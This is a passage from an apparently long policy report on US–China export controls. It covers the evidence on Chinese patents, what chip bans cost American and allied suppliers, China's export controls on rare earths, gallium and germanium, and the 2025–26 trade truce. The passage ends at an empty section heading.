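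Patents can provide more evidence of where Chinese inventors get their ideas. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) searched 6.4 million Chinese patents for scientific phrases that had already appeared in research papers, and recorded where the researchers who wrote those papers worked. They didn't use citations because Chinese patents tend to cite Chinese-language papers and often cited little before 2010. Between 2000 and 2025, Chinese papers' share of the links between patents and papers rose from 1% to 26%, while American papers' share fell from 32% to 17%. Chinese papers were also ahead in semiconductors and AI, though American papers kept a small lead in high-performance computing. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46% had first appeared in China and 12% in the United States.

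A shared phrase doesn't prove that the inventor learned anything from the paper. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used citations between patents and found that Chinese AI inventors still rely more on American frontier knowledge than American inventors rely on Chinese work. Both findings can be true, because Chinese inventors may draw mostly on Chinese research and still rely on American work more than Americans rely on theirs.

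Chen and Esposito argue from their results that restricting access to American science is becoming less effective. Their conclusion is reasonable for science but doesn't extend easily to machines. Chinese papers overtook American ones as a source for semiconductor patents while SMIC still couldn't buy or build an EUV machine, so published research was evidently not what SMIC lacked most.

### From lathes to EUV

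The 2007 rule affected goods that many companies around the world knew how to make. Chinese firms found it harder to get some of them, but the share importing such goods from countries other than the United States fell by only about 4 percentage points, from 46%. A local supplier could make a lathe somewhat better than its last one and sell it. A company developing an EUV machine has no such intermediate steps, because chipmakers can't use a machine that only partly works.

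Large jet engines were the biggest item on the 2007 list by import value, and they are closer to EUV in difficulty. When China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, its engines came from a joint venture between GE of the United States and Safran of France. The 2007 rule still allowed engines for civilian aircraft, which put less pressure on Chinese engine makers, so this is an imperfect test. But it shows that patents can rise broadly while the hardest products on a list go unreplaced for many years.

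There are also reasons to expect a stronger response now than in 2007. Chinese companies have far more experienced researchers, and the government is paying heavily for domestic chipmaking. Chipmakers have little hope that the bans on the most advanced equipment will end, so they can justify projects that would take a decade to pay off. If Cao and colleagues are right that strong firms suffer least, China's progress since 2007 should make it harder to hold back.

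But even a large increase in innovation might not make up for the original loss. Suppose a ban sets a chipmaker back five years, and make the generous assumption that 41% more patents means 41% faster progress. The company would need about 12 years to catch up to where it would have been without the ban. If the ban set it back only one year, it would need less than two and a half. Whether a ban backfires therefore depends on both the size of the initial setback and how much faster the target progresses afterwards.

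This makes the 2007 result a better guide to etching machines, deposition machines and high-bandwidth memory than to EUV. Chinese makers of these tools and memory can already learn from their customers, but the developers of a Chinese EUV machine have nothing ready to sell.

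## What do the bans cost the countries that impose them?

An export ban also takes customers away from the companies that make the restricted goods. If those companies earn less, they may spend less on research and improve their products more slowly. The country that imposed the ban could then lose the lead it was trying to protect. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral", in which weaker products bring in less revenue, leading to further cuts in research.

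Chipmakers have particular reason to worry about lost sales because they pay so much before their first sale. Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells one million or ten million. A company that loses a quarter of its sales must spread that cost over three quarters as many chips, so the design cost per chip rises by a third. China is also a large market to lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) reports that China bought 24% of the world's chips by value in 2024 and that American companies supplied about half of them.

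There is good evidence that earlier blacklistings reduced American suppliers' sales and profits, but it is much less clear whether the suppliers then did less research.

### Suppliers that lost blacklisted customers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happened to American companies when the US government blacklisted their Chinese customers (*Securing Technological Leadership?*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024). They took the Chinese names on the Entity List and two similar lists and looked them up in a commercial database of companies' suppliers and customers. The database records when each business relationship began and ended, so they could tell which companies were selling to a Chinese company when it was added to a list.

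They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists. The comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
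| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also became more cautious. They gave the affected suppliers smaller term loans, charged them more interest and wanted the money back sooner.

The suppliers didn't replace the business they lost. In the three years after a listing, they gained no significant number of customers in the United States or allied countries. They also ended at least 50% more of their relationships with Chinese companies that weren't on any list, and started at least 60% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further listings, or that a customer would pass their goods on to a blacklisted company.

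On average, only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers were Chinese, so an 8.6% fall in revenue is surprisingly large. Either the customers they lost were unusually big, as Huawei was, or something else also reduced their revenue. The method may also slightly exaggerate the losses. When a customer was added to the lists more than once, Crosignani and colleagues kept the case only if the first listing hurt the supplier's share price the most. They report similar but less precise results without this restriction.

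Crosignani and colleagues looked at 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which one of 156 suppliers had a customer added to an export-control list. Over the next 20 days, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than expected from the market's movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, so this isn't a yearly cost.

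CSIS attributes the $130 billion to the chip rules of October 2022, but that figure covers twelve years of listings in many industries. An index of 30 large chip companies fell 8% when the government announced those rules, but later recovered.

The New York Fed study is therefore strong evidence of lost sales and profits, but it doesn't cover research. The suppliers' capital spending held steady, which suggests that they didn't expect lasting damage. But that spending goes to buildings and machines, and a company can maintain it while cutting research.

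*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports similar effects from American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies also sold less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. More companies may now face such losses, since the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

### If American chipmakers lost all of China

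Long's model for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, assumes that American companies could sell no chips of any kind to China, which is far more drastic than blacklisting individual companies. Chinese customers bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024 and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, so these companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Long divides those sales among other countries according to how much of each type of chip they already make.

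| Companies from | Sales gained, first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $21 billion |
| European Union | $15 billion |
| Taiwan | $14 billion |
| Japan | $12 billion |
| Mainland China | $9 billion |
| Elsewhere | $5 billion |

American chipmakers spent 17.7% of their revenue on R&D in 2024. If that share stayed the same, as Long assumes, their R&D spending would fall by about $14 billion a year, or 24%.

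The actual rules restrict much less than this scenario assumes. They cover the best AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and sales to blacklisted companies, but most Chinese customers can still buy American chips for laptops, cars and factories. Long's mildest scenario, in which American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, is closer. It puts the loss at $7.7 billion and the cut in R&D at about 2.4%. But it doesn't estimate what the existing rules cost, because the model starts from sales in 2024, more than a year after the first AI chip rules, and leaves out any sales that American companies had already lost.

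The list of winners is also doubtful. Long assumes that the United States wouldn't use its foreign direct product rule, which in practice stops many Taiwanese and South Korean companies from filling the gap. Long also assigns American companies half of the Chinese market for every type of chip, though they hold only about a quarter of the world market for memory. Memory sales make up $16 billion of South Korea's expected gain. If American companies supplied only a quarter of China's memory, that amount would shrink to about $8 billion.

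Many of the model's inputs come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, whose members want to keep selling to China. Possible bias in these market figures is a smaller concern than the model's assumption that companies cut research in proportion to their sales. The prediction about innovation depends on that assumption.

### Research during the AI boom

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the spending of 30 leading chip companies. CSIS used managers' remarks to investors to decide which companies the controls had affected, then compared spending in the two years before each set of controls with spending in the two years after.

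| Controls | Measure | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | R&D spending | About +30% | About +30% |
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | R&D spending | +68% | +27% |

CSIS found no substantial evidence that the bans harmed innovation. But it couldn't compare patents after 2022, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months.

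Losing Chinese customers can hardly have caused the affected companies to raise their R&D spending by 68%. Many of them sell AI chips or the machines for making them, and demand for both has soared since 2023, which CSIS itself gives as a possible explanation. R&D spending would have risen by 68% if, for example, the boom had added 80 percentage points and the ban had taken away 12, but also if the boom had added 68 and the ban had had no effect. The 68% figure may also be too high because CSIS used the members of a stock index as of September 2024, by which time companies that had done badly might have dropped out.

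The 2019 comparison is more useful because it mostly predates the boom, and it shows no sign that suppliers fell behind after losing Huawei as a customer. But the groups are small, and Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that did find less innovation among American suppliers of restricted products.

Nvidia is the extreme case of a company whose growth hides its lost sales in China. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Licensed chip sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or about 2%. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, with none from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

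Nvidia's spending also shows why research needn't follow revenue. Its operating expenses, which include R&D, rose 57% over the year while revenue doubled, so those expenses fell from 10% of revenue to 8%. In the same quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, twice what Long expects the whole American chip industry would cut from R&D in a year if it lost China completely. Nvidia could therefore lose a lot of sales before it ran short of money for research.

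Even a rich chip company might develop fewer new chips if it can't sell them to China. Suppose a chip would cost $5 billion to develop and earn $6 billion with Chinese customers but only $4.5 billion without them. The company would cancel it if it lost those customers. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this effect, because companies don't usually announce the products they decide not to develop.

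Nvidia may also have lost fewer sales to the ban than the size of the Chinese market suggests. AI chips were scarce in 2025, so Nvidia could usually sell a chip meant for China to someone else. In a shortage, losing Chinese buyers mainly lowers the price, as happened with B300 rentals in late 2026. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia may have no other buyer for those chips, and the same ban would cost much more.

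### Toolmakers and allied countries

Makers of chipmaking equipment now depend on China far more than Nvidia does. ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue there, and the three big American toolmakers earned almost $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years.

American equipment exports to China fell only slightly at first, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, possibly because Chinese companies bought more machines for older chips, according to CSIS. Bonnet and colleagues studied monthly trade up to August 2024 and found that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, but found no clear effect on American equipment exports. Equipment exports from the other producing countries rose by 66% on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU and 65% for Japan. American toolmakers kept most of their Chinese sales but did not share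 in this growth.

Some of the allies' gain was temporary, because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines while they still could. The trade data end before most of the decline that followed.

Taiwan's exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China fell from the start of the American measures, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to Taiwan's close ties with the American chip industry. They also cite research by Ando and colleagues showing that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China dropped after the United States blacklisted Huawei, while Japanese toolmakers gained sales.

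Companies in these countries have to follow rules that their own governments didn't write. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, can no longer sell separate HBM stacks to China, though the worldwide shortage has reduced the harm because other customers want all the HBM they can get. European companies have lost business too. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, writes that the controls have strongly affected European chip companies and research organisations, and that they go far beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral agreement on which European export controls are based.

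The MATCH Act could increase these costs. If ASML lost half of its Chinese business because of the act, its revenue would fall by about a tenth. ASML could probably survive that, but the Dutch government would be accepting the loss for the sake of an American law.

The bans have also led China to retaliate. In May 2023 the Chinese government barred Micron's memory chips from some critical infrastructure, and the company now plans to stop supplying server chips to China. Micron's revenue fell 49% in its 2023 financial year. CSIS thinks the ban probably contributed, but it can't have contributed much, because that year ended in August and memory prices had already collapsed worldwide.

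### Does it matter who takes the lost sales?

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, which defends the controls in a reply to one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, accepts that they reduce American companies' profits but argues that the companies' position relative to competitors matters more. If a ban cuts American research by 2% and Chinese research by 10%, the American lead should grow even though both countries do less. On this view, the greatest danger is that foreign companies replace American suppliers and help China catch up, and that Chinese products then displace American ones around the world. That is an argument for persuading allies to adopt the same controls, which would reduce the American toolmakers' disadvantage by adding to the allies' losses.

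Critics think the United States has repeatedly underestimated how easily other countries find substitutes. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites machine tools in the 1980s. The United States tightened its controls after the Soviet Union used imported tools to make quieter submarine propellers, and CEPA says the tighter controls drove American toolmakers out of business. Japanese companies were already taking many of those toolmakers' American customers, which weakens the example. It still shows that controls can be most dangerous for an industry that already has strong foreign competitors.

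By that standard, Nvidia faces less risk for now than the American toolmakers. Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet demand in China, so it has little to sell abroad. American toolmakers already compete with large Japanese and European companies, and increasingly with Naura in China.

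## How can China answer with rare earths and other minerals?

Countries that impose chip bans risk Chinese retaliation as well as lost sales. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of seventeen metallic elements, and nearly all of its gallium. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of these and several other minerals, partly in response to American chip rules and tariffs. Its rare-earth controls of April 2025 forced some foreign car factories to stop work within about two months, faster than any chip ban has done visible damage.

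### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, and about a dozen countries mine them. *Rare Earths*, a data summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS) (Johnston, 2026), estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or about 69%. The United States came second with 51,000 tonnes. China also has roughly half of the known reserves.

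Before factories can use rare-earth ore, a refiner has to concentrate it and separate the elements, which is difficult because they are chemically so alike. Many of the ores also contain uranium and thorium, so refining them leaves radioactive waste. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets. China's share rises along this chain. In 2024 it produced 60% of the mined supply of the four elements that matter most for magnets, 91% of the refined supply and 94% of the strong magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its share of magnets was about 50% in 2005.

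A country that mines rare earths but can't refine them still depends on countries that can. American mines produced 45,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, but American plants produced only 4,300 tonnes of separated compounds and metals, and companies exported most of the rest. The dependence is greatest for the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the United States imports all of the refined heavy rare earths it uses.

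Gallium is not mined separately. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of it per tonne, and an aluminium company can recover it by adding equipment to its refinery. Few companies outside China do this. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary gallium, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it between 2013 and 2016, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026). China's advantage in minerals therefore comes more from its industry than from its deposits. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) reports that China was the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023, though its share of the world's reserves was relatively small.

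American companies spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025 and $165 million on rare-earth compounds and metals. Hirschman's point that the volume of trade is a poor measure of dependence applies to these minerals as much as to EUV machines.

### Where the minerals enter AI hardware

An AI processor is mostly silicon, so these minerals matter more for the equipment that makes it and the data centre around it. Gallium combined with arsenic or nitrogen makes semiconductors that suit lasers, radio equipment and power supplies. Data centres use such lasers to send data between racks through optical fibre. The glass in the fibre contains germanium, and fibre optics are the largest American use of that metal, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). Chipmakers also use a gas containing germanium to add the element to silicon.

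Rare-earth magnets are used in the motors that position wafers in lithography machines, and in hard disks and cooling fans. Some rare earths also go into "targets", solid blocks that chipmakers bombard with charged particles to knock off atoms, which settle on the wafer as a thin film. Yttrium, a rare earth, is used in tough ceramics and laser crystals, and electronics makers generally can't replace it directly with another element (Johnston 2026, *Yttrium*).

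AI hardware needs such small quantities of these minerals that an AI company could pay almost any price for them. If the optical links for a $25,000 chip needed a gram of gallium, that gram would cost 58 cents at the average American import price of 2025. A tenfold price increase would hardly matter, but a supplier with no gallium couldn't deliver the links.

### Gallium and germanium, 2023 and 2024

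China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first American AI chip ban. Each shipment needed a committed end use, so traders abroad struggled to rebuild their stocks. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

Germanium became even scarcer. China exported 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023, then 18,787 and 7,520 in the same months of 2024 and 2025. Customers who expected the licence requirement probably bought some of the 2023 exports early, but exports were still falling in 2025. The average European price nearly tripled in two years, from $1,392 a kilogram to $4,100.

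On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. It also banned all sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. According to the law firm Pillsbury, people in any country could face legal consequences in China for passing restricted Chinese goods on to American buyers.

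The ban worked much better for germanium than for gallium. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, to 7 tonnes. Imports of germanium dioxide, which come mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose by 55%, though Tolcin thinks buyers were mainly stocking up before possible tariffs. Counting both forms, the United States imported about a quarter less germanium than the year before.

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled, from 11 tonnes to 25, even though the ban lasted until November. The average price rose by about 30%. Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of primary gallium that year, so at least 16 of those 25 tonnes must have come from China, old stocks or recycling. China had directly supplied only 18% of American gallium metal in the years before, with more coming from Canada and Japan. The simplest explanation is that some Chinese gallium reached the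 United States through other countries, though a little may have arrived legally in the last weeks of the year.

In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products. Chipmakers use tungsten in the contacts between transistors and wiring. The price of tungsten rose sixfold by early 2026. The IEA attributes the rise to both strong demand and export controls on minerals.

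### Seven rare earths, April 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and magnets containing them, whatever the destination. President Trump had announced large tariff increases two days earlier, so this was a response to tariffs more than to chip rules. China also banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations and put 11 others on its "unreliable entity list", which restricts their business with Chinese companies.

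Officials needed time to process the applications, and exports of the controlled metals and magnets fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to get magnets, and some cut production or closed factories temporarily. Exports recovered over the following months as officials granted licences, but prices outside China stayed high. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) found that prices in Europe were up to six times those in China.

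The factories stopped because they couldn't get a cheap part for which they had no ready substitute, not because prices were high. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

AI hardware was less exposed to the magnet controls. According to Pillsbury, China's commerce ministry exempted electronic components and products made from the controlled magnets. A Chinese factory could therefore export finished electronics without a licence, while a European motor maker needed one for loose magnets.

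### Foreign goods, October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), equipment and technology for refining rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds. Adding holmium closed a way around the earlier controls, because magnet makers had been switching to it since April.

The most ambitious part was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) (MOFCOM is the Chinese commerce ministry), which extended the controls to goods that companies made and traded entirely outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, targets and parts if

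- Chinese rare earths from a short list made up at least 0.1% of the product's value; or
- the product used Chinese rare earths and its maker had relied on Chinese refining, magnet-making or recycling technology.

This copies the American foreign direct product rule and the rule on foreign goods with US components, but the usual American threshold is 25%. Under the Chinese threshold, a $2,000 motor containing $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium would need a licence. A complete lithography machine probably wouldn't reach that threshold. A $200 million machine would have to contain $200,000 worth of the listed rare earths, equivalent to over 800 kilograms of dysprosium oxide at the average price for 2025. The notice therefore threatened spare parts more than new machines, unless officials read it more broadly.

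Military users, companies on China's control lists and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies could expect a refusal. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the subsidiary provision as mirroring the American Affiliates Rule. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, the equipment for such chips, and AI with potential military uses. The newsletter Geopolitechs notes that these categories closely resemble those in American chip rules.

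The controls applied only to exports to places outside mainland China. A Dutch company could have sent a motor for a lithography machine to SMIC without a Chinese licence but would have needed one to send it to TSMC in Taiwan. Applicants would also have had to tell Chinese officials who their customers were, much as applicants for H200 licences have to tell American officials.

The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion in the car industry. This figure is the total value of products that depend on rare earths, so it's an upper limit on the direct loss rather than a forecast. Manufacturers would use up their stocks, redesign some products and get licences for others. The measures' effects were hardly tested, because China suspended them on 7 November, a day before most were due to start and more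 than three weeks before the rules on foreign-made goods were.

### The truce and its extensions

The American Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, ten days before China's announcement. The timing and the matching 50% threshold suggest China was replying to it. But Chinese officials could hardly have drafted detailed lists of furnaces, chemicals and alloys in ten days, so they had probably prepared most of the package earlier and waited for an occasion to use it.

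Trump and Xi then met in South Korea and agreed to a one-year truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users. It would also end its investigations of American chip companies, let the Dutch company Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exporting ordinary chips, and buy American soybeans. The United States would cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule and some measures against Chinese shipping. It made no promise about AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment.

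The April controls were still in effect in December 2025, and China had begun to issue general licences only to selected exporters. The White House was therefore too optimistic when it said that these licences amounted to the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China can stop issuing licences, so it kept most of its leverage even while the minerals were flowing.

China also took new measures during the truce. In January 2026, during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan, it tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, and it later put 20 Japanese organisations on a watch list. In June it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth producers, according to Gupta (2026) of S&P Global. The measures against Japan matter for chips because the United States relies on Japan to help restrict chipmaking equipment.

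American and Chinese negotiators met again in New York and Washington in September 2026. On 9 November, just before the truce was due to lapse, China extended its suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its measures against the American organisations. On 24 November it suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until 27 January, Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

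| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force, with general licences promised for American users |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users, 2024 | In force |
| Licences for tungsten and four other metals, February 2025 | In force |
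| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | In force |
| Export ban on 16 American organisations, April 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Five more rare earths, refining equipment and technology, foreign goods, October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The Affiliates Rule did not come back into force on 9 November 2026 either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January, the same day that the suspension of China's October controls ends. The Bureau has not repealed the rule, so it will come back into force unless officials extend the suspension again.

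### China's draft controls on AI technology

In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed to control exports of AI itself. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreign customers could still use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that developers have already published. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

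These controls would give China much less leverage than its mineral controls. Few foreign companies depend on unpublished Chinese AI, since the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and American models are ahead. The main effect may be at home, where the government could stop a Chinese lab from taking its best methods abroad.

### Has the mineral threat restrained American chip policy?

The clearest case of restraint is the Affiliates Rule, which the United States suspended after only six weeks. Squire Patton Boggs warned that the United States could bring the rule back if China were slow to license rare earths. When the truce ran out, the two governments extended both suspensions to the same date.

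The timing of two other decisions also suggests that China's minerals may have influenced American policy. The Trump administration had relented on the H20 by July 2025, a few months after China imposed its rare-earth controls, and it announced the H200 sales a month after the truce began. But Nvidia was lobbying for both decisions, and some officials wanted China to depend on American chips anyway. The H200 policy is weak evidence of China's influence because it doesn't appear in the terms of the truce.

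The November 2026 rule on remote access is the best evidence against the idea that China's minerals restrain American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it a week after the two countries had extended their truce and days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The rule is a large step, since by ChinaTalk's estimate it threatens more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use. The Bureau says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. Since the Treasury leads the trade talks with China, the officials behind the rule presumably knew what China could do with its minerals and went ahead.

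China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later the commerce ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban. It may have wanted to protect the wider trade deal, or to save its response for January. The approaching deadline gave both sides something to bargain over at the summit (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

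Mineral threats therefore seem to have held back one broad American measure, the Affiliates Rule, without protecting China from new chip rules. This may be because the Affiliates Rule was easier to give up. It created paperwork for exporters in many industries, whereas the limits on AI chips have strong support in Congress, and a president who traded them away would have to answer for it there. Morrison Foerster says the new chip rule arrived amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chip diversion.

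The threat of retaliation also restrains China. It has never enforced its rules on foreign-made goods, although it could have let them take effect in November 2026. If China enforced them, the United States could immediately bring back the Affiliates Rule and further restrict chips, parts and servicing. Each government has reason to hold back its most disruptive measure, because using it would invite the other to do the same.

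### How do the two levers compare?

| | American chips and allied equipment | Chinese minerals and magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Time until serious damage | Months to years, because existing chips and machines keep working | Weeks to months, once stocks run out |
| Time to replace | Probably past 2030 for EUV; AI chips depend on memory and yields | About eight years for an average new mine; longer for a full supply of magnets |
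| Leakage | Large for chips and rented compute, very small for EUV machines | Large for gallium, apparently smaller for magnets |
| Value of a stockpile | Falls as newer chips come out | Lasts for years |

A mineral ban takes effect faster than a chip ban because factories use up their materials, while chips already bought keep working. American gallium users held about 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025 and used 19 tonnes that year, so at that rate their stocks would last about two months.

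The same difference makes minerals easier to stockpile than chips. A year's supply of gallium for American users would cost about $11 million at 2025 prices. The IEA estimates that a reserve of magnet rare earths, covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China, would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. Such a reserve would prevent China from closing factories within weeks and give governments time to negotiate, though it wouldn't replace Chinese refining. China can't protect its AI labs by stockpiling chips, because the labs would need ever more of them and the stored chips would soon be out of date.

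Metals are also easy to divert. All the gallium metal that the United States imported in 2025 would take up about four cubic metres, and nobody can tell from a refined ingot which brokers have handled it. In 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, so a smuggler could make a large profit on a small shipment. Magnets are harder to get through a middleman because manufacturers order them in particular shapes and grades, which would help explain why car factories closed in 2025 while gallium kept arriving.

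China's mineral controls are less precise than the American chip controls. A limit on AI chips falls mostly on AI companies, but a shortage of magnets would first hit carmakers around the world, including those in countries that China would like to keep from joining the American controls. China gives up very little revenue by refusing to sell, however. Long estimated that American companies would lose $77 billion a year if they could sell China no chips at all, which is hundreds of times what the United States spends on imported rare-earth compounds and metals.

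### New refineries outside China

China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects that it will fall to 70% by 2035 if companies finish their planned projects on time. Most of the change so far has come from the United States and Malaysia. American output of separated compounds and metals rose from 800 tonnes in 2023 to 8,900 in 2025, still far less than the 51,000 tonnes American mines produced.

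Other countries are further behind in refining heavy rare earths, which China restricted first. At least five American companies were building plants to refine them in 2025, but none had sustained commercial-scale production, and no American plant could refine yttrium on a fully commercial scale. The US military has lent $150 million for a plant at the Mountain Pass mine in California, and an Australian company plans another in Malaysia.

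Supply outside China falls furthest short of demand at the magnet stage. Existing and already expanding facilities outside China would meet about half of demand there for mined magnet elements in 2035, a quarter of demand for refined ones, and well under a fifth of demand for magnets. A country that builds only mines and refineries would still have to send its metals to China and buy back the magnets.

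The IEA estimates that closing these gaps would take about $60 billion over ten years. That is about half of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter, so rich countries can afford it. The harder problem is that the plants may not make money, because refineries for critical minerals cost 20% to 150% more to build outside the country that dominates the market, and about 50% more to run. Some equipment is also scarce. Only one company outside China sells the machines for an important process that improves magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

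China has tried to protect its lead in rare-earth processing. It banned exports of refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The suspended controls of October 2025 would also restrict furnaces, presses and chemicals, along with help such as training, repairs and joint research. If China enforces them in January, new plants outside China could open later than planned, even if China keeps exporting the minerals.

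Gallium should be easier to replace, since one or two plants could supply the whole country. According to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*, a refinery in Louisiana plans to recover 50 tonnes a year from aluminium waste, more than twice what American companies use. But Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, warns that in such a small market the extra supply could make the price crash. China could also cause a crash, because its plants could make about 700 tonnes a year more than they do now, fourteen times the planned output in Louisiana. Private investors are unlikely to take that risk unless a government guarantees them a minimum price or agrees to buy the metal.

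## How do mutual bans change the course of technology worldwide?

Mutual bans slow technology down partly by making companies duplicate existing work. The magnet plants and refineries that companies are building outside China mostly repeat what Chinese plants already do, and Chinese toolmakers are trying to reproduce machines that ASML and Applied Materials already sell. But bans also change what researchers work on, because they tend to look for ways to save or replace whatever has become scarce or expensive. Economists call this directed technological change. It can produce inventions that help other countries too, which might make up for part of the slowdown.

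### Smaller markets and fewer shared ideas

In many industries, as manufacturers gain experience, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number made so far doubles. Suppose it falls by 20% per doubling. If one market splits into two equal halves, each half will have made only half as many units as the whole market would have, so each unit will cost 25% more (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

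An unequal split hurts the smaller side far more. With the same learning rate,

cost after the split ÷ cost in a single market = share^(−0.32)

where the share is that side's part of cumulative output. A side with 90% of output pays about 3% more, while a side with 10% pays more than twice as much.

The penalty builds up gradually because both sides keep the experience they had before the split. If the split is equal, costs are about 10% higher by the time world output would have doubled once, and about 16% higher after two doublings. In the long run, each side is one doubling behind, which is a one-year delay if output doubles every year, as it can in a young industry.

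Trade in goods also spreads ideas. A chipmaker that buys a foreign machine learns from using it and from the engineers who service it, and the toolmaker learns from a demanding customer. When the trade stops, much of that learning stops too, even if nobody bans scientific papers.

### How large could the losses be?

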